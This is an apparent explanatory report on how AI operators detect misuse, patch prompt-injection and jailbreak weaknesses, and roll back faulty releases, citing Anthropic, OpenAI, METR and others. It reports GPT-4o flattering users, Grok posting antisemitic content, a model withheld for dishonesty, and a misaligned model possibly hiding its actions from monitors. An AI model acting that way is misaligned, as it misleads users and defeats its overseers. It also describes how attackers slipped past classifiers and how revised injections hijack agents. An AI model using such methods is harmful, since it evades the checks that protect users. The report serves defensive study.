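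Anomaly detection looks for departures from normal use, without requiring a theory about what the attacker wants. Examples include an account that sends a thousand times more requests than usual, or a hundred new accounts that are active at the same hours. But unusual behaviour is often innocent. If an operator tracks 10,000 measures and each leaves its normal range by chance one day in 1,000, the operator gets on average 10 meaningless alerts a day. New products, school holidays and news events add many more.

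Even an attack that causes a very large anomaly may not be stopped quickly. Anthropic accuses operators linked to its Chinese competitor Alibaba of secretly collecting Claude's written reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic says the campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly three million exchanges a day at its peak. It looks for such campaigns in metadata, the technical details about an account rather than the content of its conversations. Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, but the traffic moved to another, and the company counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026.

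### Comparing accounts

Some deception can't be seen in any one conversation. A studio in China used Claude to run characters on more than 20 dating apps that told customers every member was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic says the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

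A classifier would have had little to flag, because users of a companion app ask for flirting under an invented name. The victims could hardly have helped detect the misuse either, because they believed they were talking to people and had no reason to know that Claude was involved. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to networks that resell access to AI models. Anthropic says it often stops such accounts through general checks for account abuse, which are based on how an account behaves rather than on what the model writes.

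Counting flags by account can also help with the base-rate problem. Suppose the 10 million daily exchanges come from a million users with 10 exchanges each. If false alarms were spread at random, then across the whole service, any user would get three in one day only about once every two months. Three flags on one account in a day would therefore be strong evidence of an attack.

In practice, however, false alarms are not spread randomly across users. A toxicologist may set off a weapons classifier every working day, and an honest specialist's account can look much like an attacker's. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins within state-supported programmes, work that could lead to medicines or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic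 concludes that nobody can reliably infer a person's intent from such technical content, and that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

#### Following known offenders

Investigators can also start from people they have already caught. Offenders often reuse network addresses, payment details or software, so one confirmed case can lead to others whose content looks innocent. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. The classifiers had not blocked the request, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. But the account's logins came from network addresses also used by a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude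 in a few days.

Tracking known offenders still produces false leads. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity it linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The method also depends on a history that a new attacker does not have.

Attackers can also hide behind an established customer's history by using stolen API keys, the credentials that let a company's software call a model. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and research groups. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the attacks appeared under the names of legitimate customers and mixed with their normal traffic. Anthropic reports another case in which criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. An operator that trusts old accounts more than new ones will be slower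 to suspect such activity.

### Human investigators and outside reports

People can connect facts that no automatic layer considers together. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic could have treated the case as closed, but investigators looked further because the application came from apparently civilian researchers and placed the work at a military institute.

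Investigators traced one blocked request to the organisation behind it, a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform sent some requests through a service that stored no conversations, so those exchanges left no logs to search. It also passed requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found that month, but it does not say how long the platform had been running.

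A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 sites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The sites exposed their coordination on 11 September 2025 by publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic found the agency's account while investigating influence operations in the region, and shared hosting linked the sites to it. Anthropic's report covers only operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so this one ran for at least 11 weeks before Anthropic disrupted it. Most of the articles drew little response from real readers.

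In a third case, outsiders noticed the misuse first. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare daily pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Most of it read like the work of a local journalist. Anthropic began its review after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. Anthropic does not say how long the user had been active. After removing the account, it built automatic detection based on the user's behaviour, which might catch a similar operation without a tip.

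These cases show that several layers can produce the first clue. They cannot show how often monitoring succeeds, because a threat report contains only the operations that a company found. Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not a fair sample even of the operations it found.

#### Getting reports to the right company

Operators can encourage outside reports by paying for them, as Peng and colleagues recommend for jailbreaks. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw. It works only if people report flaws instead of exploiting them, and some may do both. Anthropic describes a criminal who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

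Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, which included about 200 experts from outside the government. Participants were unsure where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If no journalist writes about an attack, other companies it threatens may therefore never hear of it.

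The company best placed to notice an attack may also not be the one that can fix the model. A developer often does not know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company monitors this and shares what it learns. Rao and colleagues add that activity logs may contain personal data, which a company cannot legally pass on without consent. Anthropic shared technical traces from several of its cases with other AI companies and the platforms involved, so they could search their own records without receiving whole conversations.

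### Evidence of blind spots

When a monitor produces no flags, it may be broken, or there may have been nothing to flag. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed. The discovery suggested that Anthropic had underestimated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. To help detect such gaps, an operator can send harmless test cases through the live system every day and check that the monitor flags them. These tests would reveal a failure that affects only some of the traffic, as long as they cover the same routes as the traffic.

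Coverage can also vary between models. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a researcher had sent Claude thousands of messages over several weeks for help studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The strong classifiers on Anthropic's better models would have blocked the work, so the researcher did it all on two of its weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models gave only limited, mostly clerical help. The case still shows that a strict monitor on one model can move an activity to another model where the operator is less likely to notice it.

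The attacker may be the model itself. A misaligned model, which pursues aims its developer did not intend, might hide what it was doing. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards or training.

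Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. They also came to think, because of examples Anthropic left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If so, outsiders who rely on published reports will tend to overestimate how much a company's monitors catch.

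The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. Criticism that an outside body publishes under those terms is fairly good evidence that the weaknesses are real, but it does not establish how many attacks or misbehaving models the monitors would miss.

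Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also become less dependable, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that check actions, such as which files an agent opens and where it sends data, depend less on what the model writes. But without the reasoning, many harmful actions look like ordinary work. For example, an agent may delete a folder as sabotage or because the user asked it to.

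There is no accepted standard for judging these monitors. In workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, which tools to trust and what to do after finding an anomaly. The report also cites a warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live systems. It collects the views of practitioners and researchers and does not measure how well monitors perform, so it cannot show how common missed attacks are.

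Operators could measure part of this themselves by having testers run new attacks on the live system without warning the monitoring team, using test accounts and harmless targets. They could then record how many attacks the team found, how long each took to find and which layer gave the first clue. If the team found 12 of 20, the operator would know that unfamiliar attacks often get through. The figure would overstate the team's ability to catch real attackers if they were more inventive or patient than the testers.

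## Does a fix stop more than the attack that prompted it?

A well-made fix usually stops reworded versions of the attack that prompted it, but does much less against attacks that work differently. How much else it stops depends on which part of the system the operator changes and how varied the examples used to develop the fix are.

### The choice of fixes

An operator that has confirmed an attack can ban accounts, add a filter rule, change the system prompt, retrain a classifier or retrain the model. In this table, the time for a retrained classifier comes from one company's published record. The other times are rough estimates.

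| Fix | Time needed | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Minutes | One customer, until they open another account | Cuts off innocent people who share the account |
| Filter rule | Minutes to hours | Messages containing a known pattern | Blocks harmless messages with the same pattern |
| System-prompt change | Hours | Attacks the model can resist once reminded | Changes replies to everyone |
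| Retrained classifier | About a day | Variations on known examples | Can block harmless requests that resemble attacks |
| Retrained model | Weeks or longer | Methods that appear in the training attacks | Can make the model worse at ordinary tasks |

Banning an attacker's account does not fix the weakness the attacker exploited. When Anthropic banned one pool of the accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to another pool. Bans also do little to stop prompt injection, because the attack runs through the victim's account and the attacker may not have one.

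Rewording an attack often gets it past a filter rule. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) raises a similar concern about classifiers that screen incoming text. The most effective attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people play on employees, and OpenAI compares detecting such an attack to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI therefore also checks what the agent does. A safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation. The system then asks the user or blocks the transfer. Such a check can stop new attacks, as long as they end in a transfer of this kind.

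*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using five fixed prompt injection attacks and the simulated tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Prompt change: mark where outside text begins and ends | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
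| Prompt change: repeat the user's request after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Classifier: PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| Classifier: PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Retrained model: PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PromptGuard's results varied widely around its average. It stopped nearly every attempt at three of the attacks but let through 20% and 31% of attempts at the other two. Both classifiers discard any flagged message entirely, so the agent loses information it needs for the user's task. The retrained model did best, but it is He and colleagues' own system, and none of these attacks was adapted to the defences.

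### Blocking a family of jailbreaks after one example

Peng and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether a fix stops attacks beyond the one that prompted it. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, covers six families of jailbreak, including some that disguise a request and some that build up to it over several turns. The team also prepared an altered version of each family to imitate an attacker who adjusts a method after a fix.

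The team started with one or more successful jailbreaks from each family. A language model summarised the strategy behind each example and wrote variations that applied it to other harmful requests, with about 1,000 attempts per family. The team used these variations, together with harmless requests, to build five defences:

- filter rules that a language model writes;
- an extra instruction added to each user's message;
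- a retrained classifier;
- a classifier that sees the five most similar known attacks before it judges a message;
- a simpler statistical classifier.

They tested each defence on three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. Given one example from each family, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the same kind of attack and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. The filter rules cut the rate more than 15-fold on the same kind of attack but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions.

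When the team retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, an average of 12% of attacks succeeded across both kinds. Adding all the variations reduced this to about 1.3%. The number of variations mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote them.

Peng and colleagues assume that an operator can recognise a successful jailbreak, even if only after the reply has been sent. In their test, another language model made that judgement. A real operator may have no example to build a fix from, since some attacks look like ordinary use in the logs.

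The researchers also prepared the altered versions in advance, but a real attacker could test an attack against the updated classifier and revise it until it worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may be able to exploit it.

### The same idea on live traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in a commercial product. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a classifier that screens traffic to and from language models. Since April 2026, the company has used a largely automatic process to retrain the classifier when something gets through.

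Sangfor's staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, adds some of the easier ones, and retrains the classifier.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. These figures count from when staff begin to confirm the threat, so they exclude detection time. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training examples. Sangfor passed it to its staff after two failures.

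Sangfor's process only partly relaxes Peng and colleagues' assumption. The company learns of new threats from customers, its own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. Software also measures how much each live conversation differs from the training data and sends clusters of at least 30 unusual conversations to staff, who decide whether each cluster is a threat.

The published scores run from 0 to 100 and combine missed threats with false alarms. The first round targeted one way of disguising harmful requests. It raised the classifier's score on a published attack of the same type, which the team had not trained on, from 74.8 to 94.0, but the score on a second kind of disguise stayed at about 57. Five rounds aimed at other threats raised the score on the second disguise only to 68.7, and a round aimed at that disguise then raised it to 97.0.

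Each fix worked well against the kind of attack that prompted it but poorly against other kinds. Sangfor sells the product and employs some of the researchers. The test attacks did not adapt to the new versions, and the system handles only single exchanges, so it has not been tested against attacks that build up over a conversation.

### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

Peng and colleagues wait for an attack and then respond. For its Atlas browser, OpenAI tries to find attacks before outsiders do. The process it described in December 2025 has five steps:

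1. OpenAI trains a language model to attack the browser agent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and the training strengthens those that succeed.
2. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator returns the actions the browser agent would take and the reasoning behind them, which OpenAI does not show to the public.
3. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, often several times, before settling on a final attack.
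4. OpenAI retrains the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those it currently fails to resist. Engineers also use the records to improve monitors and other safeguards.
5. OpenAI releases the retrained agent to users.

The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. One new class of attack led OpenAI to update Atlas for all users. OpenAI's post gives no figure for the reduction in successful attacks, and Tech Digest reported that a spokesperson declined to say whether the new measures had measurably reduced them.

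Seven months later, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026) reported figures for a stronger attacker, also called GPT-Red. The paper calls the model's training the largest safety training run ever documented. GPT-Red trained at the same time as a varied group of defending models. It earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

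According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct attacks. One class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that retraining can stop most attacks in a class, since OpenAI was measuring a method of attack rather than a single stored prompt.

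GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. But OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, and Atlas users face a greater risk from instructions hidden in web pages and emails. Such indirect attacks succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average in OpenAI's tests, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Neither figure measures how many real attacks the Atlas update prevented.

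### When more attack examples gave weaker agents

In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection of successful attacks can produce a weaker defence. They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same models on 560 practice tasks. Each tool trains a language model to write injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

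The team then retrained copies of each model on each collection, some with reinforcement learning and others by having them imitate correct actions. The final test used 40 tasks from a different benchmark and three attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks repeatedly revised their injections, for up to about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack against each agent. The last column covers a third tool, which He and colleagues built.

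| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

The agent retrained on PISmith's larger collection was the weaker one in three of the four comparisons. The gap was eight tasks out of 40 in the first row and only one or two in the others. Chance alone would produce a gap of eight about one time in ten. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The comparisons are between retrained agents, so they do not show that retraining made any of them easier to hijack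 than before.

He and colleagues think the main reason is repetition. An attack tool rewarded for every success gets no extra reward for finding a second strategy once one works. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording rather than strategy. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent retrained on thousands of these reworded attacks may learn to resist one strategy but remain vulnerable to others.

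To test this, the team used a language model to describe the strategy behind each injection, then combined the descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another model scored how well each list explained attacks from outside the collection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 early in training, and PISmith's also stopped improving.

The team's own tool adds a reward for new strategies:

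**extra reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)**

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so a failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. A successful attack that repeats a known strategy earns almost nothing extra. The tool regularly updates its list of known strategies, so a new strategy also stops earning extra once it becomes familiar. The tool's score on outside attacks reached about 0.6.

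This tool produced the largest collection, 8,299 injections against Qwen3-4B, and that collection gave the strongest agent in every row of the table, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. He and colleagues do not claim to have shown that repetition is the only cause. Nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement.

A contest that the computing company Lambda ran with researchers at Berkeley gives some independent support for sorting attacks by strategy. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* analyzed 1,433 winning attacks and found that many used the same trick in different businesses. For example, a fake approval that deceives an expenses agent works much like one that inflates a supply-chain order. Attackers can reuse an unfixed trick across several products, so an operator that fixes it could protect all of those products at once.

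### What repeated fixes do to harmless requests

Small errors can add up when an operator keeps adding filters. Suppose each new filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, and different filters block different requests. At Sangfor's rate of 15 new threats in two months, an operator who adds one filter per threat would add 90 in a year, which together would block 4.5% of harmless requests.

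All five of Peng and colleagues' defences increased refusals of harmless requests, although the team considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier caused the smallest increase. The test may understate the problem, because the harmless requests came from WildChat after a filter had removed inappropriate content. The filter probably left few of the borderline questions that an overly strict classifier is most likely to refuse.

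Retraining can also reduce false alarms if the training data include harmless requests that resemble the attack. Sangfor's original classifier wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless requests written in the same style as one kind of disguised attack. When Ming and colleagues retrained it on harmful and harmless examples of that style, the figure fell to 1.7%. Across six rounds, the classifier's scores rose on five of six general safety benchmarks and fell by 0.2 points on the other.

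Agents can lose more of their usefulness after a fix, because an agent that stops work whenever it sees something suspicious resists attacks but fails its user. In He and colleagues' test, Llama 8B completed 40.2% of harmless tasks before retraining, but only 15.5% after it learned by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. With the team's own training method, it completed 41.2%. That method teaches the agent to check whether outside text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual steps in the agent's reasoning, which helps the agent ignore an injection without abandoning the task.

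The losses don't have to grow with each round. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) reports on a web agent that went through three rounds of general training and then three against simulated attacks. Its completion rate without attacks rose from 74.9% to 79.3% after the general training and to 81.3% at the end. Under attack, it rose from 48.1% to 54.3% and then to 57.5%, so about two-thirds of that gain came from the general training.

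### Does patching only chase attackers?

Critics such as Charlie Eriksen of Aikido say that finding and fixing attacks leaves the underlying problem in place. The best recent evidence for this view is *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested seven web agents on 1,024 tasks. Stored injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of the tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise each injection for up to 64 attempts, success rates rose to 31% to 95%.

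The attack success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% on a single attempt to 65% over 64 attempts with revisions. Repeating the same attack 64 times without revising it would succeed at most about 27% of the time, so the revisions greatly increased the success rate. GPT-5.5 was this vulnerable even though OpenAI had used forerunners of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.3. However, injections that tried to make the model change something, rather than just give a false answer, succeeded on only 29% of tasks.

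Results from He and colleagues are more favourable to patching. An attack that could make up to 248 attempts succeeded against the open model GPT-OSS-20B on 92.5% of tasks before retraining and 10% afterwards. The attacker was a small model, and the team ran only one round of attack and retraining, so a stronger attacker might do better. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a fix only blocks one particular wording.

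Whether patching discourages attackers depends on what they can earn before the fix. A new method is worth finding if:

**gain per day × days the method works > cost of finding it**

If an attack method costs $2,000 to find and earns $500 a day, the attacker breaks even after four days, so an operator that detects and fixes it in three leaves the attacker with a loss. But if the fix blocks only the original wording, and a new wording costs $20 to find, the attacker recovers the $20 in about an hour.

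The operator has costs too. Retraining Sangfor's small classifier takes about six hours on eight specialised chips, plus staff time and the cost of writing examples. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest runs of its kind. An operator can spread these costs over all its users, but an attacker who sells a method can also spread the cost of finding it. Patching favours the operator most when each fix forces attackers to find a new strategy and earlier fixes keep working. To keep earlier fixes working, Sangfor retrains on examples from every past threat. After five more rounds, the classifier's score on the first threat had fallen by only 0.4 points.

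Most published tests count attempts rather than money, so they cannot show whether costs are rising faster for attackers or defenders. One exception is Anthropic's bounty programme, where participants needed an estimated 30 hours of work to find a serious weakness in the company's newest weapons classifier. That much work would deter many casual attackers, but probably not a criminal group that could sell the result.

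Permanent restrictions may also interfere with harmless tasks less than some earlier tests suggested. In He and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of harmless tasks under CaMeL, the design that separates planning from untrusted text. The SecureClaw team had measured 30% on the same benchmark with a different setup. An operator can keep such restrictions in place while retraining the model, so an attacker who finds a new strategy must also find a harmful action the restrictions allow.

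## How fast can a bad release be reversed?

Returning to an earlier version is usually faster than building a fix, because the earlier version already exists and has worked before. A prepared operator can switch in minutes. But the failures documented below lasted from 16 hours to about six weeks, and most of that time usually passed before the operator began to reverse them.

### What a fast rollback requires

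The operator needs a record of everything that was running before the release, including the weights, system prompt, classifiers and serving code. Each release should have a version number that covers all these parts, and engineers should be able to restore one part without disturbing the others. A dated list of changes also helps them find the cause of a problem. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change it had made that day.

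The old version must also be ready to run on enough hardware. Suppose an operator runs its assistant on 1,000 groups of chips, keeps the old version loaded on 50 of them, and can convert 40 more each hour. Converting the other 950 takes about 24 hours. If failures fall steadily over that period, users encounter about as many as in 12 hours of full exposure. A complete spare copy would cut the switch to minutes but double the hardware. The operator could keep the spare only for the first few days after each release, but several of the failures below took longer to notice.

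Engineers also need switches that work without new code, because writing and installing code during an emergency takes time and can introduce another fault. They should test the switches regularly, since one that nobody has used for months may no longer work.

The operator should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback and who may order it. A trigger might be a flag rate that stays at twice its normal level for an hour. The person on duty should be able to act on it without first persuading the team that built the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes something similar for jailbreaks. Staff would score each jailbreak on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe class, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.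 It is also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it withdrew the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, though the account gives times only as days and parts of days.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
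| The next two days | Staff watch early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear to OpenAI |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback finishes, after about 24 hours |

Detection took about three days from when the first users received the update. The time to mitigate depends on what counts as stopping the harm. The prompt change came within hours of the conclusion reached on Sunday, but the full rollback took about two days.

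OpenAI says it took a full day to roll back its ChatGPT update in order to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Peters reports in *OpenAI undoes its glaze-heavy ChatGPT update* that the rollback started on Monday night and reached free users before paying ones.

OpenAI says the prompt change removed much of the harm but gives no figure. Suppose it halved the number of bad replies, and the rollback began 20 hours later and moved users across steadily over 24 hours. The prompt change would then have reduced users' exposure after Sunday night from the equivalent of 32 full hours (20 plus half of 24) to 16. Starting the rollback 16 hours sooner would have achieved the same reduction without the prompt change.

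#### Why the tests passed it

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their responses with other users'. The test also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it favoured the same trait that the training had rewarded.

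None of the offline tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

The expert testers who had doubts were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over their vague unease, which Willison (2025) considers the biggest mistake of the episode. The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, since testers may well feel that something is slightly off about releases that turn out fine.

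OpenAI promised to let such doubts block future launches even when A/B tests look good, and to treat deception and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Consistent with that promise, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over the model's dishonesty, even though the model had become less lazy (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

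### Failures in prompts, servers and settings

#### Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to public posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code that supplies Grok's instructions. The change accidentally restored old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler.

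Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. Staff saw the replies the next morning and began investigating, but xAI did not disable the chatbot on X until the change had been live for 16 hours. That puts the shutdown at about three in the afternoon, several hours after staff noticed the problem. xAI tested the instructions to find the lines responsible and later deleted all the restored instructions. It could have turned the replies off in the morning, because that did not require knowing the cause.

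The failure may also have begun earlier than xAI says. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to encourage politically incorrect claims. If that change contributed, 16 hours understates how long the failure lasted. Czopek thinks Grok's training probably played a part too, and restoring an old prompt does not change the training.

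#### Claude's servers in 2025

Anthropic took weeks to resolve the routing and serving faults of August and September 2025. The routing fault affected few requests at first but hit some users repeatedly because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

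The fix was also slow to install. Anthropic began deploying its routing fix on 4 September, but it took until 16 September to reach all of the company's own platforms and Google's cloud service. Deployment on Amazon's service was still under way when Anthropic published its postmortem. A company that serves a model on several kinds of hardware, partly through other companies, has no single control for updating every deployment at once.

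#### Claude Code in 2026

The faults in Claude Code are the best documented case of 2026, and one of them came from a deliberate change. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because the higher setting sometimes made the program appear frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and Anthropic restored the old one on 7 April. Changing a default takes little work, so Anthropic spent nearly all of those 34 days reaching the decision.

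The bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning was harder to find. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from staff who tried to reproduce it. It had also gone unnoticed in human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of studying it first. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's postmortem does not confirm every claim in this audit, although the symptoms match closely. Anthropic says that users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

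The harmful line in the system prompt lasted only four days. Anthropic had found no problem with it in weeks of internal tests, but saw the 3% drop when it ran broader tests during the investigation, and immediately removed the line. It now plans to run broad tests on every prompt change. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, it will also add a gradual release and a soak period, a wait during which slow-developing faults can appear.

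#### How long each failure lasted

The table separates the time to detect from the time to mitigate where the operator's account makes this possible. Otherwise it gives the total.

| Failure and start date | Cause | Who noticed | Time to detect | Time to mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery, 24 April 2025 | Retrained model | OpenAI, partly from user feedback | About 3 days | Hours for the prompt change, about 2 days for the rollback |
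| Grok's extremist posts, 7 July 2025 | Old instructions restored | xAI, the next morning | Overnight | Several hours |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers, 5 August 2025 | Routing error | Users | About 3 weeks | About 1 week to the first fix, up to 12 more days to install it |
| Stray characters from Claude, 25 August 2025 | Server misconfiguration | Users' reports led to the investigation | Not separable | 8 days in total |
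| Claude choosing wrong tokens, 26 August 2025 | Compiler bug exposed by new code | Anthropic for one model, users for another | Not separable | 9 and 17 days in total |
| Claude Code reasoning less, 4 March 2026 | Changed default | Users | Days | About a month |
| Claude Code forgetting its reasoning, 26 March 2026 | Software bug | Users | Not separable | 15 days in total |
| Claude Code writing worse code, 16 April 2026 | Line in the system prompt | Anthropic, during an investigation prompted by users | Up to 4 days | Immediate once found |

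Some total durations don't apply to every model. The stray characters affected Sonnet 4 for the full eight days, but Opus 4 and 4.1 for only 56.5 hours, a figure Willison (2025) takes from Anthropic's notices.

Companies chose to explain these cases in public, so they are not a fair sample of all failures. They do suggest that the speed of a reversal depends more on how obvious the failure is than on how hard it is to undo. Grok's posts were public and shocking, and xAI noticed them overnight. The routing error made some answers slightly worse, and Anthropic took about three weeks to begin investigating.

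Ordinary outages show the same pattern. Anthropic can evidently act fast when software counts the failures. In September 2026, several Claude models began returning errors at 00:50 UTC. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records a public notice after seven minutes, a known cause after 27 and an end to the errors after 80. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes a similar outage in June, which brought a notice within six minutes and ended in just under two hours.

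### When going back is wrong or difficult

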